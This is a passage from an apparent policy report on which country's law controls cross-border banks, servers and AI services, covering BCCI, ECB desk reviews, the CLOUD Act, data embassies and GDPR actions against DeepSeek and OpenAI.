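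*The Regulators* (1992), a chapter of the US Senate report on BCCI by John Kerry and Hank Brown, gives each supervisor's reason for regarding the group as someone else's responsibility. Luxembourg's supervisor found that 98% of the group's activities fell outside its jurisdiction. The Cayman Islands attracted banks by not regulating them. The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank and left the leading role to the countries where it was registered. The Federal Reserve had no authority over BCCI's small American branches, because individual states had licensed them. For years BCCI also used two auditors, one for Luxembourg and one for the Caymans, so no outsider checked the accounts of the whole group.

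American regulators tried to find out who controlled the banks that BCCI's associates were buying. In 1981 the Federal Reserve let a group of Middle Eastern investors take over a Washington banking company, later First American, after the investors and their lawyers assured it that BCCI was neither financing nor directing the purchase. In fact, BCCI had lent the investors money against the shares and was the secret owner. A control test works badly when the regulator has to rely on what the buyers say about who is in control.

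In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that BCCI move its British branches into a separate British company, which would have made the Bank of England the lead supervisor. The Bank of England discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, an executive director, later explained to a parliamentary committee that "you become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate."

That December, Bank of England examiners spent a week at BCCI's treasury in London. One official wrote in an internal memorandum that "the real head office" occupied six floors of 100 Leadenhall Street, and that Grand Cayman was "a tax haven used as a booking centre". The official concluded that the Bank of England was in effect BCCI's main supervisor, and proposed offering BCCI a better legal status for its British branches if it moved its central staff out of London.

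BCCI moved its treasury, which had made huge losses, to Abu Dhabi. Kerry and Brown write that the Bank of England did not object to the move, but the minister told Parliament that the Bank of England had insisted on it. On either account, British regulators gave up their hold over the part of BCCI that had just lost the most money.

Luxembourg then pressed for a "college" of supervisors from several countries, which formed in 1987. At its first meeting, in April 1988, members discussed BCCI's largest loans but did not ask for a timetable to reduce them. In April 1990 Price Waterhouse, by then the auditor of the whole group, reported that some transactions in the accounts of the Cayman company and other offshore banks were "false and deceitful". The Bank of England kept the finding secret while Abu Dhabi's government agreed to cover the losses. The Bank also approved the transfer of BCCI's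 headquarters, officers and records to Abu Dhabi, where American investigators later had great difficulty reaching them.

In June 1991, a later Price Waterhouse report described fraud on a significant scale at BCCI. Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, was also close to an indictment that would probably have caused the bank to collapse. On 5 July 1991, the Bank of England and supervisors in several other countries closed BCCI together. The British branches alone had about 50,000 sterling accounts, the Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament (Hansard, 1991).

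In the 1970s, BCCI's supervisors could each see only part of the group. By the end of 1985 the Bank of England had found the head office and identified the booking centre, but it did not want to take charge. Thomas Bingham, the judge who led the British inquiry, found that the Bank had a duty to refuse a licence to any group whose structure prevented the Bank from ascertaining how the business was done. An MP read out the passage in the 1992 debate recorded in Hansard. The minister replied that, according to Bingham, nobody had established concrete evidence of malpractice by 1979. He had argued earlier in the debate that BCCI was profitable that year, its auditors had no reservations and Luxembourg had not complained. But Luxembourg's silence offered little reassurance, because its authority saw almost nothing.

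The move to Abu Dhabi also shows a weakness in control tests. Changing a bank's registration does not change who runs it, but its managers can move to another country and take the files with them.

### Supervising the group as one bank

In 1975 the Basel Committee, a forum of banking supervisors from leading economies, issued its first principles for dividing this work, which it revised in 1983 in a text called the Concordat. The principles were recommendations, and the BCCI case showed that a supervisor could fail to apply them. In July 1992 the Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* turned some of them into four rules that members expected each other to observe.

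The first rule requires every international bank to have a capable home supervisor that practises consolidated supervision, which means examining all the companies in a group together as if they were a single bank. Trades between the companies cancel out, as the mirror swap between Frankfurt and London did, and a group can no longer hide a loss by moving it to a company that someone else audits. The home supervisor must also be able to check the figures and block corporate structures that obstruct its supervision.

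Under the second rule, a bank needs consent from both its home and host supervisors before it opens abroad. The two supervisors must also discuss which of them should lead if the location of the bank's management makes the usual division of work unsuitable. If neither raises the matter, the Basel Committee treats both as having accepted the usual division. The Bank of England could therefore no longer find a head office in London and leave Luxembourg in charge without taking responsibility for that choice.

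The third rule gives home supervisors the right to collect information from a bank's foreign offices. The fourth lets a host country refuse entry to a bank whose supervision falls short. A host may still admit such a bank, but it must then supervise the local operation itself. The Committee cannot order a country to do anything, so the standards get their force from the threat of refusal. A small state that wants its banks to open in London or New York has to supervise them properly. Port inspectors put similar pressure on careless flag states, but they act after a ship arrives, whereas a banking supervisor can refuse a bank before it opens.

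Congress had already passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991, which barred new foreign banks that lacked consolidated supervision at home and let the Federal Reserve examine any foreign bank's office in the United States. Kerry and Brown pointed out that the law would still admit a bank from a country where such supervision existed but was lax.

*Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), an article in a George Washington University law journal, raised similar doubts about the Basel standards. It judged that they did not significantly improve supervision and left gaps through which banks could escape it. In *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996), the Basel Committee and a group of offshore supervisors proposed ways around problems in applying the standards. The 1992 article came too early to draw on experience with the standards, but the 1996 report supports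 part of its judgment.

The EU instead barred banks from separating their legal and actual headquarters. A 1989 directive had mentioned this principle only in its non-binding preamble, and Bingham recommended making it a requirement. The European Parliament and Council (1995) did so in Directive 95/26/EC, which Britain's financial conduct regulator calls the *Post-BCCI Directive* in its glossary. Under the directive, a bank with a registered office must have its head office in the same member state, and its preamble adds that the bank must actually operate there. Supervisors must also refuse a licence if the bank's close links with other companies, or the laws of a non-EU country that govern those companies, would prevent effective supervision.

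The head-office rule would have forced BCCI's Luxembourg company either to register in Britain or to move its management to Luxembourg. The Cayman company was outside the EU, so the rule could not have applied to it directly, though Luxembourg would have had clear grounds for refusing a licence to its Luxembourg sister company. The EU's 2013 banking directive keeps the rule among its licensing requirements and also requires that at least two people effectively direct the bank's business.

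### The desks behind the Frankfurt offices

The American bank in the swap example would satisfy all these rules. Its Frankfurt subsidiary has both its registered office and its head office there, and the Federal Reserve supervises the whole group. But consolidated accounts would not help the subsidiary if the London affiliate failed, because they leave out the trade between the two, which is the one that matters most to the subsidiary.

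After Brexit, many banks booked trades in one country and managed them from another. Until the end of 2020, a bank in London could serve clients across the EU under its British licence. After that, it needed a licensed company inside the EU to keep those clients, and several international banks opened or expanded subsidiaries in the euro area. IFR's article *ECB targets 56 trading desks in "empty shells" clampdown* lists eight that came under ECB scrutiny: JP Morgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Barclays, HSBC and UBS.

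The ECB feared that these subsidiaries would be "empty shells", banks with a licence and a balance sheet but too few people or powers to manage their own risks. In 2018 it told banks that it expected them to book trades with EU clients in the EU and keep the ability to manage those risks there, without depending heavily on mirror trades or remote booking. In May 2020 it began to check whether they did, one trading desk at a time, in its desk-mapping review. A trading desk is a team that deals in one kind of product, such as government bonds or share options.

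*The desks mapping review* (Enria, 2022), by the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, reported the first findings on 264 desks at seven banks. The ECB had examined an eighth bank separately. About 70% of the desks still booked back-to-back. Another 20% or so were split desks, where the bank duplicates its main foreign desk inside its euro-area company to manage the risk that arises there. Most of the desks' risk was therefore still managed abroad.

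The ECB ranked the desks by their risk-weighted assets, their trading income, the face value of their trades and the number of trades they handled. Risk-weighted assets count a bank's positions according to how risky they are and determine how much capital it must hold. Counting trades helped identify desks that had little measured risk but would be hard to run in an emergency. The ECB judged 56 desks, or 21%, material enough to need action, and did not order every desk to move. Enria put the 56 desks' share of the seven banks' trading risk at about 46%, while the ECB's *Post-Brexit stocktake and the way forward* (2023) gives around 40% of a total of €91 billion.

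For those 56 desks, Enria listed four measures that the ECB might order. A bank might have to:

- appoint a head of desk inside the euro-area company, with pay linked to that company's results
- employ enough traders, of sufficient seniority, and give them the systems to manage risk locally
- set firm rules and controls for any trades that staff abroad book into the company
- limit how much the company hedges with the rest of its own group

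By November 2023, the ECB expected banks to run 14 of the 56 desks entirely from the EU and to strengthen local staff and powers at the others. The number of traders was to rise from 174 to 306. Banks also had to station independent risk managers near the traders, because the ECB wanted someone on the spot to challenge trades. For European government bonds and euro swaps, banks planned substantial trading teams in the euro area, while for shares they mostly preferred split desks.

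The banks were then still commenting on draft decisions. They would have up to 18 months to comply after receiving the final ones, so a bank that received its decision in early 2024 had until some time in 2025. The 2023 figures show what the ECB expected and what the banks proposed, not whether the new traders have the authority their job titles suggest.

In 2024 the EU extended the approach to branches, which are offices of a foreign bank rather than separate companies. Directive 2024/1619 requires the EU branches of non-EU banks to keep a register of the business they book or originate there and to manage that business themselves. Under the directive's timetable, these duties apply from January 2027. A non-EU bank will also generally need a branch or subsidiary in the EU to take deposits or lend there, with several exceptions.

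### The cost of keeping capital and staff in each country

Banks object that this divides operations that work better together, which makes trading more expensive. Suppose a French client wants to pay a fixed rate on the same day a British client wants to receive one. A single desk can offset the two swaps without an outside hedge. Separate desks in Paris and London may each have to pay an outside dealer for a hedge. Each desk also needs its own traders, systems and risk managers, and small teams have less experience of unusual products.

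The safety objection is harder to dismiss. Suppose the European business needs €30 million of capital to survive a very bad year and the British business needs €40 million. A common simplification treats their losses as independent, so that their worst years seldom coincide, and capital as proportional to volatility. One pool covering both then needs only the square root of 30² + 40², or €50 million. Splitting the pool raises the requirement to €70 million, and the money may still be in the wrong place. A €45 million loss in Europe would bankrupt a subsidiary with €30 million of its own, even with €40 million in London, whereas the €50 million pool would have absorbed it.

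Supervisors reply that the pool is available only while the group is healthy and willing to share. In a crisis, the parent may need all the money itself, and supervisors in its home country may stop money from leaving. Enria warned that the competing interests of companies and authorities can lead to this kind of ring-fencing. The best-known example is the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Its main London company relied on New York for daily cash and went into administration on the morning the cash failed to arrive.

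BIS's *The insolvency liquidation of a multinational bank* (1992), a Basel Committee study, used BCCI's liquidation to compare the insolvency laws of Luxembourg, Britain and the United States, because the bank's failure had fallen under all three. In December 1991 BCCI's liquidators agreed to forfeit some $500 million of its American assets, and a separate arrangement determined how much of that money would help depositors abroad. Where BCCI held its assets therefore mattered a great deal to its creditors, although it had helped supervisors little in working out who ran the bank.

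Local staff are also useful before a crisis. Enria argued that offshore risk management makes it harder for a bank to spot and measure its own risks in ordinary times. Sending profits abroad also gives local managers less reason to care about the risks that remain with the subsidiary. In the swap example, the Frankfurt subsidiary's chief executive would answer for a €100 million contract that earned the subsidiary €20,000 a year.

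Pooling risk is cheaper and probably safer on most days, but local capital and staff matter on the few days when the group cannot or will not help. The ECB concentrated on the largest desks and left most of the rest alone. It also conceded that banks may manage some foreign-exchange risks better from one centre and that complex products might justify the same treatment. A supervisor has an interest in seeing jobs and business move to its own territory, so its claims about safety deserve some suspicion. But Enria denied that the ECB had relocation targets, and its orders left out nearly four-fifths of the desks, which supports his denial.

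### Who can approve, hedge and close a trade

A subsidiary passes the ECB's test if its own staff can run its trades without help from the rest of the group. A registered office and job titles count for little, so supervisors have to check whether the staff have the authority and resources to do this.

The ECB expects a subsidiary's executive managers to work in the EU and to have full control over its balance sheet and the trades in its accounts. They need the power to refuse a trade that colleagues in London want to book there. A manager who also works for the London company may find it awkward to refuse, so the ECB accepts such dual roles only in exceptional cases. It is concerned about pay for the same reason, because a head of desk whose bonus depends on London's profits has an incentive to approve the trade.

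The subsidiary must have shown that it can hedge its main risks with several outside dealers. It needs contracts with them in its own name, because a dealer is unlikely to negotiate terms with an unfamiliar bank in the middle of a panic. It also needs access to clearing houses, payment systems and other market infrastructure, with an alternative if it normally connects through London. A bank cannot justify dependence on London by cost savings alone.

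The ECB wants each subsidiary to have a continuity plan for losing access to the group. The subsidiary must keep enough people who know the trades and have the authority to deal with them, and its contracts must keep the computer systems running. It must also be able to produce complete daily reports and check prices for itself, because it needs both to wind down its positions.

If the London company failed overnight, Frankfurt's staff would have to find the manufacturer's swap in their own records, work out what it was worth and buy a replacement hedge before rates moved much further. If they needed a password or signature from London to do any of this, then the London company had operational control of the swap all along, even though Frankfurt's name was on the contract.

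Like the test behind the ISM Code's "Company", this test depends on who runs the operation. The ECB also requires some of the people with control to be within its reach, whereas a flag state applying the Code accepts that a ship's manager may be in another country.

A regulator could similarly ask whether staff at an AI company's local subsidiary can refuse to launch a model in their country, see the records of how it behaves and cut off local customers without permission from headquarters. The comparison with banks fails on hedging, because Frankfurt can replace London's swap with one from any willing dealer, whereas the subsidiary of a closed-model developer has no other supplier of the same model and usually no copy of the weights. Its staff could not repair the model if headquarters stopped responding. They might still be able to switch off the service in their own country, a much smaller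 power that would be enough to comply with some shutdown orders.

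## What a server's location decides: tax, data requests and data embassies

Servers have no registered nationality, as ships do, so which country's law applies to a server depends on the legal question. Under tax treaties, the answer depends first on where the machine is, then on who controls it and where that company's people work. American law on access to stored data applies according to who can retrieve the data, regardless of where the machine is. In a data embassy, two governments agree to put machines in one country under the law of the other. Company B, the hypothetical Singaporean firm that runs its modified model on rented Malaysian servers, would get a different answer under each.

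### When a server creates a tax bill

Under most tax treaties, a foreign country may tax a company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, meaning a fixed place of business through which it works. The definition comes from Article 5 of a model treaty written by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and tax offices and courts rely on the OECD's commentary when they apply it. Online shops made the definition hard to apply in the 1990s, because a company could sell from a computer in a foreign country without sending anyone to look after it.

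The OECD circulated a draft answer in September 1999 and a revised one, *The Application of the Permanent Establishment Definition* (2000), the following March. It adopted the rules at the end of 2000. A website is not tangible property, as San José State University noted in a summary of the 1999 draft, so it cannot be a place of business by itself. The server that holds the website is a physical object and can be a place of business if the company keeps it in one location long enough, even if no staff work there. The commentary compares it to the automatic pumps that oil companies use, which also earn money without staff present.

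The server must also be at the company's disposal. A company that owns a server, or leases and operates one, usually meets this condition. A company that pays a host to store its website usually does not, even if it chose the country where the site is hosted. A server also does not count if it does only preparatory or auxiliary work, such as advertising, gathering market data or holding a spare copy of a site for security. Concluding sales, taking payment and delivering a digital product go beyond such work, as does running a commercial AI model, since the customer is paying for the answers the server computes.

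Company B rents capacity from Company C, so under the OECD rule Malaysia would normally have no claim on B's profits and would tax only what C earns from hosting. If B instead bought the servers and placed them in C's building, they could be a permanent establishment. AI companies often use an arrangement in between, such as reserving a whole cluster of chips for several years and deciding what runs on it. The commentary's general test is whether a company has the effective power to use a place, and by that test a long exclusive lease looks closer to ownership than to web hosting.

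Britain's tax authority, HMRC, disagrees with the other OECD members and holds that a server cannot be a permanent establishment on its own, whether the business owns or rents it. This position probably costs Britain little tax revenue, because a server with no staff attracts very little taxable profit.

The reason is in Article 7 of the model treaty, which lets the other country tax only the profits attributable to the permanent establishment. Officials work these out by treating the establishment as a separate firm and looking at the work it does, the assets it uses and the risks it bears. Since 2010, the OECD's approach has assigned risks and valuable intangible property mainly to the place where people make the important decisions about them. No one makes such decisions at an unattended server, so officials treat it much like a contractor that keeps machines running for a fee.

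Suppose B's own servers in Malaysia cost $10 million a year to run, and B's service earns a profit of $40 million. If an independent contractor would charge its costs plus 8%, Malaysia may tax $800,000 of the profit, or 2%. The other 98% is taxable in Singapore, where the engineers who modified the model and the managers who sell it work, although every answer came from a machine in Malaysia. This calculation is simplified, and some countries do not follow the OECD's method, but a more careful calculation would give a similar result. A data centre can still bring its host country a good deal of money through property tax, jobs and the profits of local hosting companies.

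The OECD's most recent work on permanent establishments has also been about people. The most significant new guidance in its November 2025 update concerns employees who work remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *OECD issues 2025 update to the OECD Model Tax Convention* (2025).

### Emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug-trafficking investigation. The warrant relied on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress had passed before email companies routinely kept customers' messages abroad. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. Its system had stored them there based on the country the customer gave when signing up, which Microsoft did not verify.

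Microsoft's staff could have copied the emails without leaving the United States. The US government therefore argued that the warrant worked like a subpoena, which obliges a company to produce documents it controls wherever it keeps them. Microsoft answered that a warrant authorises a search, that this search would happen in Ireland, and that the United States should use its legal assistance treaty with Ireland. The Irish government told the court that it would consider a request under the treaty quickly.

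Two judges in New York sided with the government in 2014, but an appeals court reversed them in July 2016. American statutes normally apply only within the United States unless Congress provides otherwise. The appeals court reasoned that Congress had written this statute mainly to protect the privacy of people's messages, and that the intrusion on privacy would take place in Dublin, where Microsoft would seize the messages. The full court split 4–4 on whether to rehear the case, which left the ruling in force. The dissenting judges thought the conduct that mattered was Microsoft's disclosure to the police, which would take place in the United States.

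The ruling protected a foreign customer from an American search, but also any American criminal who had claimed to live in Ireland. It was harder to apply to Google, whose network split files into pieces and moved them between countries automatically, so the company could not always name one foreign government to which investigators could send a treaty request. In early 2017 a magistrate judge in Philadelphia declined to follow the Microsoft ruling and ordered Google to hand over such data.

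The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018. A month later, before it had ruled, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. The Act requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and in April the Supreme Court dismissed the case because nothing remained to decide.

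The Act uses a control test, but an American court must also have jurisdiction over the provider. American courts have jurisdiction over companies with head offices in the United States, and may have it over a foreign cloud company that does enough business there. They generally read "control" to include documents that a company has a legal right to obtain, and some include whatever it can obtain in practice. An American parent company can therefore seldom avoid a warrant by pointing out that its Irish subsidiary owns the server.

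If Company C in Malaysia belonged to an American cloud group, a prosecutor in New York could probably use a warrant to obtain the German doctors' questions stored on its machines. The Act would not let the prosecutor make anyone switch the model off. It also does not require a provider to decrypt data it cannot read, so a customer who holds the only keys still has real protection. Encryption helps less with an AI service, because the model normally needs to process the question in readable form.

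*Why legal control beats location in data sovereignty*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly by Jake Madders, correctly argues that a London data centre with a parent company in Virginia is still within reach of American law. But Madders goes too far in concluding that location "provides almost no real protection". A server's location determines whose police can enter the building and whose courts can seize the machines. Madders runs a hosting company that stands to gain if customers leave the large American providers. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act takes a view of ownership similar to Madders's. Its four levels of cloud independence range from storage inside the EU to freedom from interference by non-EU governments.

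### Two laws and one company in the middle

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, EU countries may recognise or enforce a foreign court's or authority's order to hand over personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A company may still have some other lawful ground for sending the data abroad, but in 2019 the EU's data protection authorities concluded that a provider could seldom lawfully comply with a CLOUD Act warrant that had no such agreement behind it. An American cloud company served with a warrant for a German customer's data may therefore face contempt of court in New York if it refuses. If it obeys, it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

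Congress foresaw the problem and let providers ask a judge to cancel or narrow an order if the customer is not American and lives abroad, and if disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has signed a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have signed agreements. The EU opened talks in 2019 but still had no agreement in 2025. Without an agreement, a provider can only ask the judge to weigh the foreign law under older principles of respect between courts, and American judges have often ordered disclosure anyway.

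The EU objects when other countries apply this kind of rule to it, but it has one of its own. Since August 2026, its e-Evidence Regulation has let judicial authorities in one member state order a provider that serves customers in the EU to hand over data, wherever the data is stored. An American company with EU customers can therefore receive such an order for data in Virginia. Neither the EU nor the US now treats location as a limit on its own investigations, though each still relies on its privacy law to limit the other's.

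### How many data centres have a foreign operator

How far a claim on operators could extend depends on who runs the world's data centres. The best available count is the 775 projects outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues examined. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign" computing projects for each of 193 countries, and checked the results by hand. They found projects in 123 countries, with existing and planned investment of $360 billion. Because of the question's wording, the sample probably over-represents projects that governments promoted as national achievements.

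The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. They began with a list of well-known firms and assigned each to the country of its head office: Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Equinix to the United States, Huawei and Alibaba to China, and OVH to France. Then they checked each case and excluded companies that had only lent money or supplied hardware.

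| Head office of the operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The country of the site (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but those include the largest. Their share of investment rises to about 75% when projects without a known operator are excluded. In 26 countries, the researchers could attribute investment to American operators but none to Chinese ones, and in 8 countries the reverse was true. The Chinese figures are probably too low, because public information is scarce.

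The definition of an operator covers companies with very different powers. Equinix mostly rents out space, power and network connections to customers who bring their own machines. It can cut a customer off but normally cannot read what is on the customer's disks. Amazon owns the machines it rents out and can usually see which account is using which chips. A government that wanted records of AI training would get much more from Amazon, although both count as American operators in the table.

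If a company has its head office in the United States, the US government has only a claim over its foreign sites, and Richardson and colleagues expect that officials would have to negotiate that claim with the host country. The United States also has leverage over these sites through hardware, because every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs. The American chip rule of November 2026 relies on that leverage.

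### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Governments that store their records abroad have the opposite worry to the New York prosecutors, because they want the country where the server stands to have no authority over it. In 2007 cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites, and the country later began looking for a place abroad to keep copies of its most important databases. *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (2026), by Allan, traces the idea to diplomats who carried hard drives of state data to Estonian embassies. Embassies have little room for servers, however, and the business newsletter EnterpriseAM notes that it is uncertain whether the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects diplomatic missions, would cover a separate data centre.

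Estonia and Luxembourg therefore signed their own treaty in 2017. Luxembourg supplies space in a state-run data centre, and Estonia uses it to store copies of registers such as those of its population, land and companies. The treaty makes the Estonian part of the building inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission and Luxembourg's courts may not order a search or seizure there. In an abstract published by Legal Theory Blog, the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa describes the arrangement as a special treaty regime that gives a data centre diplomatic status. An ordinary backup in a foreign cloud stays subject to local courts and warrants.

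A treaty between two states does not remove a third state's authority over its own companies. Nighat (2026) reports in *Data embassies* that Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia all helped with the technology for Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg. If an American supplier could still retrieve the Estonian data, an American warrant might reach it through that supplier without anyone entering the building. Nighat concludes that such embassies are sovereign mostly in name. That seems too strong for Estonia, which mainly wanted to keep the state running if it lost its own data centres. A copy in Luxembourg serves that purpose whoever made the servers.

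### Saudi Arabia's draft hubs

Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Bahrain had instead passed a general law in 2018 that lets foreign customers' data in its data centres stay under foreign law. Saudi Arabia's technology regulator published the most elaborate version, a draft Global AI Hub Law, for consultation on 14 April 2025. Despite its title, the draft contains no rules about how AI systems should behave. It sets out three types of hub, each of which is a data centre in Saudi Arabia or a physically separate part of one.

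| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A foreign government (the "guest country"), for its own use | A company, for itself or its subscribers | A Saudi-incorporated provider, for its customers |
| Whose law applies | The guest country's | The guest country's | For customers' content, that of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
| What it requires | A treaty with Saudi Arabia | A treaty, with the guest country vouching for the company's compliance | Saudi approval of the provider and of the foreign state, with no treaty needed |
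| Who could inspect an AI system in it | The guest country | The guest country's authorities | Authorities of the customer's state |

The last row is an inference from the draft's general rules. A virtual hub's "customer content" includes software, applications and documents, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, so it should also include the weights of a model that a customer uploads. If Company B moved its model into a virtual hub, and Saudi Arabia had approved Singapore as a foreign state, Singapore's authorities would have powers of oversight, investigation and enforcement over B's content. Singapore's courts could issue binding orders about that content, and Saudi authorities would help to enforce those orders, as CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) explains. An order to stop the model could therefore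 reach the provider even if B ignored it.

In a private hub, the guest government that runs the AI system would also be the only one entitled to inspect it. Saudi inspectors could enter only as far as the treaty allowed. If the system attacked computers in a third country, that country would have to complain to the guest government, much as a state reports a badly run ship to the state whose flag the ship flies.

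The draft leaves Saudi Arabia two ways to stop a system. In virtual hubs, its authorities may act if they reasonably consider that hosting or processing some content could be a harmful act against the kingdom or another state. For every type of hub, the Council of Ministers may end the arrangement to protect the country's safety, national security or sovereignty, or because diplomatic relations with a guest country have ceased. The law would then continue to apply for at least 120 days so that customers could move their data elsewhere. That is reasonable for a ministry's archives but too slow for a dangerous AI system. In an emergency the government could cut off the electricity, but doing so would break its promise to the guest country.

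Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026) lists it as not yet in force, and Nighat still described it as a draft in late August. EnterpriseAM's *The India-UAE plan to offshore sovereign data* reports that in January 2026 India and the United Arab Emirates announced they were exploring data embassies in each other's territory, as part of a partnership that also includes 2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said the two governments might still have to work out a regulatory framework, New Kerala reported. The same month, Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported that G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, was offering governments "digital embassies" in its data centres.

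The purpose of data embassies has changed since Estonia's treaty. Estonia's embassy holds copies of data whose originals are in Estonia. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital Embassies Get a Global Rulebook in WEF and Bain White Paper* describes growing interest among countries that cannot build large AI data centres at home and would like to use foreign ones under their own law. A country that ran its hospital AI only in the Gulf would have nothing at home to fall back on if the arrangement ended.

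### How far the comparison with a ship's flag goes

A data embassy, like a ship's flag, lets people in one country work under the law of another, and some governments can sell this arrangement. A flag state sells the use of its own law, while Saudi Arabia would sell space in which other states' laws apply. A careless flag state earns fees from ships whose accidents happen elsewhere, but Saudi Arabia would have the machines on its own soil and would suffer some of the consequences of a badly run hub. That gives it a reason to choose its guests carefully.

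A ship's flag determines which country's law applies on the high seas, where no country has territory. A server always stands in some country, so a data embassy has to displace the law that already applies there. It is most like a ship that never leaves a foreign port, where local inspectors can detain it. The guest country asks its host to give up this kind of local enforcement, which has worked best against substandard ships, and the host can take the power back with 120 days' notice.

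Since the Saiga ruling, other states have generally had to accept a ship's flag, but a hub agreement binds only the governments that sign it. The United States could still serve a warrant on an American company that runs a Saudi hub, and the EU could still apply its AI rules to a system in the hub if people use its output in Europe.

Virtual hubs would, however, share a weakness of ship flags, because the governing law depends on where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, and a company can choose where to incorporate as easily as a shipowner chooses a register. An AI company could set up a subsidiary in the most lenient approved state, have it sign the hosting contract, and keep running the model from somewhere else. Saudi Arabia could limit this by approving only states with serious regulators, but the published summaries mention no requirement that the customer be managed from the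 state whose law it uses.

A flag covers a whole ship and its crew, but a hub's legal status would cover only the copy of the model inside it, not B's engineers in Singapore or copies on other machines. If B's model gave a German hospital dangerous advice from a Saudi hub, an order from a Singaporean court could stop that copy, but B could load another in Malaysia the same day. German regulators would have no authority inside the hub. They would have to act against Company D, which sells the system in Germany, or try to make B comply even though it has no office there.

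## Privacy regulators and AI companies with no local office

Since 2018, European regulators have been able to apply the GDPR to companies with no office in Europe. The law uses a control test to decide who is responsible for the use of personal data. For companies based outside the EU, it also uses an effects test to decide whether the law applies.

The controller is the party held responsible, meaning whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to use personal data. A company that only handles data on a controller's behalf, as a host usually does, is a processor and has fewer duties. In the hospital example, the German hospital is a controller because it chose to send patients' details to the AI service. If Company B in Singapore kept the doctors' questions to train its next model, it would become a controller for that use.

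Article 3 sets the law's reach. It covers any controller or processor with an establishment in the EU, even if the data is elsewhere. It also covers a company with no establishment there if its use of data relates to either of two activities:

- offering goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU
- monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU, as far as that behaviour takes place there

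Server location does not matter under either rule. A foreign company that Article 3 covers must usually appoint a representative in the EU, much like the authorised representative in the AI Act. The representative receives letters from regulators and the public but has no power over the service, and regulators do not hold it liable for the company's breaches.

### DeepSeek's reply to the Italian regulator

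In late January 2025, millions of people downloaded a chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Altroconsumo, an Italian consumer group, complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind the service what data they collected, where it came from and what legal basis they had for using it. They had 20 days to answer, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

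The companies behind DeepSeek replied to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, a day after it questioned them. They wrote that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered them to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

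The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), relies on Italian users' continued access to DeepSeek. The app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked, existing users could log in, and DeepSeek was limiting new registrations only because of cyberattacks. The Garante concluded that the companies "unquestionably" offered a service to people in Italy.

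The order gives too little argument for that conclusion. According to the GDPR's preamble, the fact that people in the EU can access a website does not by itself prove that the company means to serve them, and the Garante itself complained that DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English. The better evidence is that the companies had offered the app in Italian stores until that week and that Italian users had already opened accounts.

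The Garante also found that the companies had failed to cooperate, explain the legal basis for each use of data, or appoint a representative. It treated the storage of data in China as a security breach, so the servers' location counted against DeepSeek but was not the reason the law applied.

The order seems to have had little practical effect. DeepSeek had withdrawn the app before the Garante acted, and the website ran on servers that Italian officials could not access. Disobeying the order is a crime in Italy, but the companies' address was in Beijing. The order did not cover DeepSeek's open-weight models, though an Italian firm that ran one on its own computers would be a data controller within the Garante's reach.

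Other authorities have since turned to companies with a local presence or to other laws. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content, after DeepSeek had declined to withdraw them from German stores. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the stores to consider such a report but leaves the decision to them. The same month, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case because DeepSeek gave users too little warning that its answers could be false. It closed the case around the turn of the year after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. DeepSeek had earlier denied operating in Italy, and it probably agreed to the change because clearer warnings were easy to add.

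### How OpenAI's fine disappeared

OpenAI had no recognised European office when the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, first acted against it. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April on condition that OpenAI make a list of changes, and the service was back by the end of the month. The order worked because OpenAI wanted Italian customers and could block and restore their access from California.

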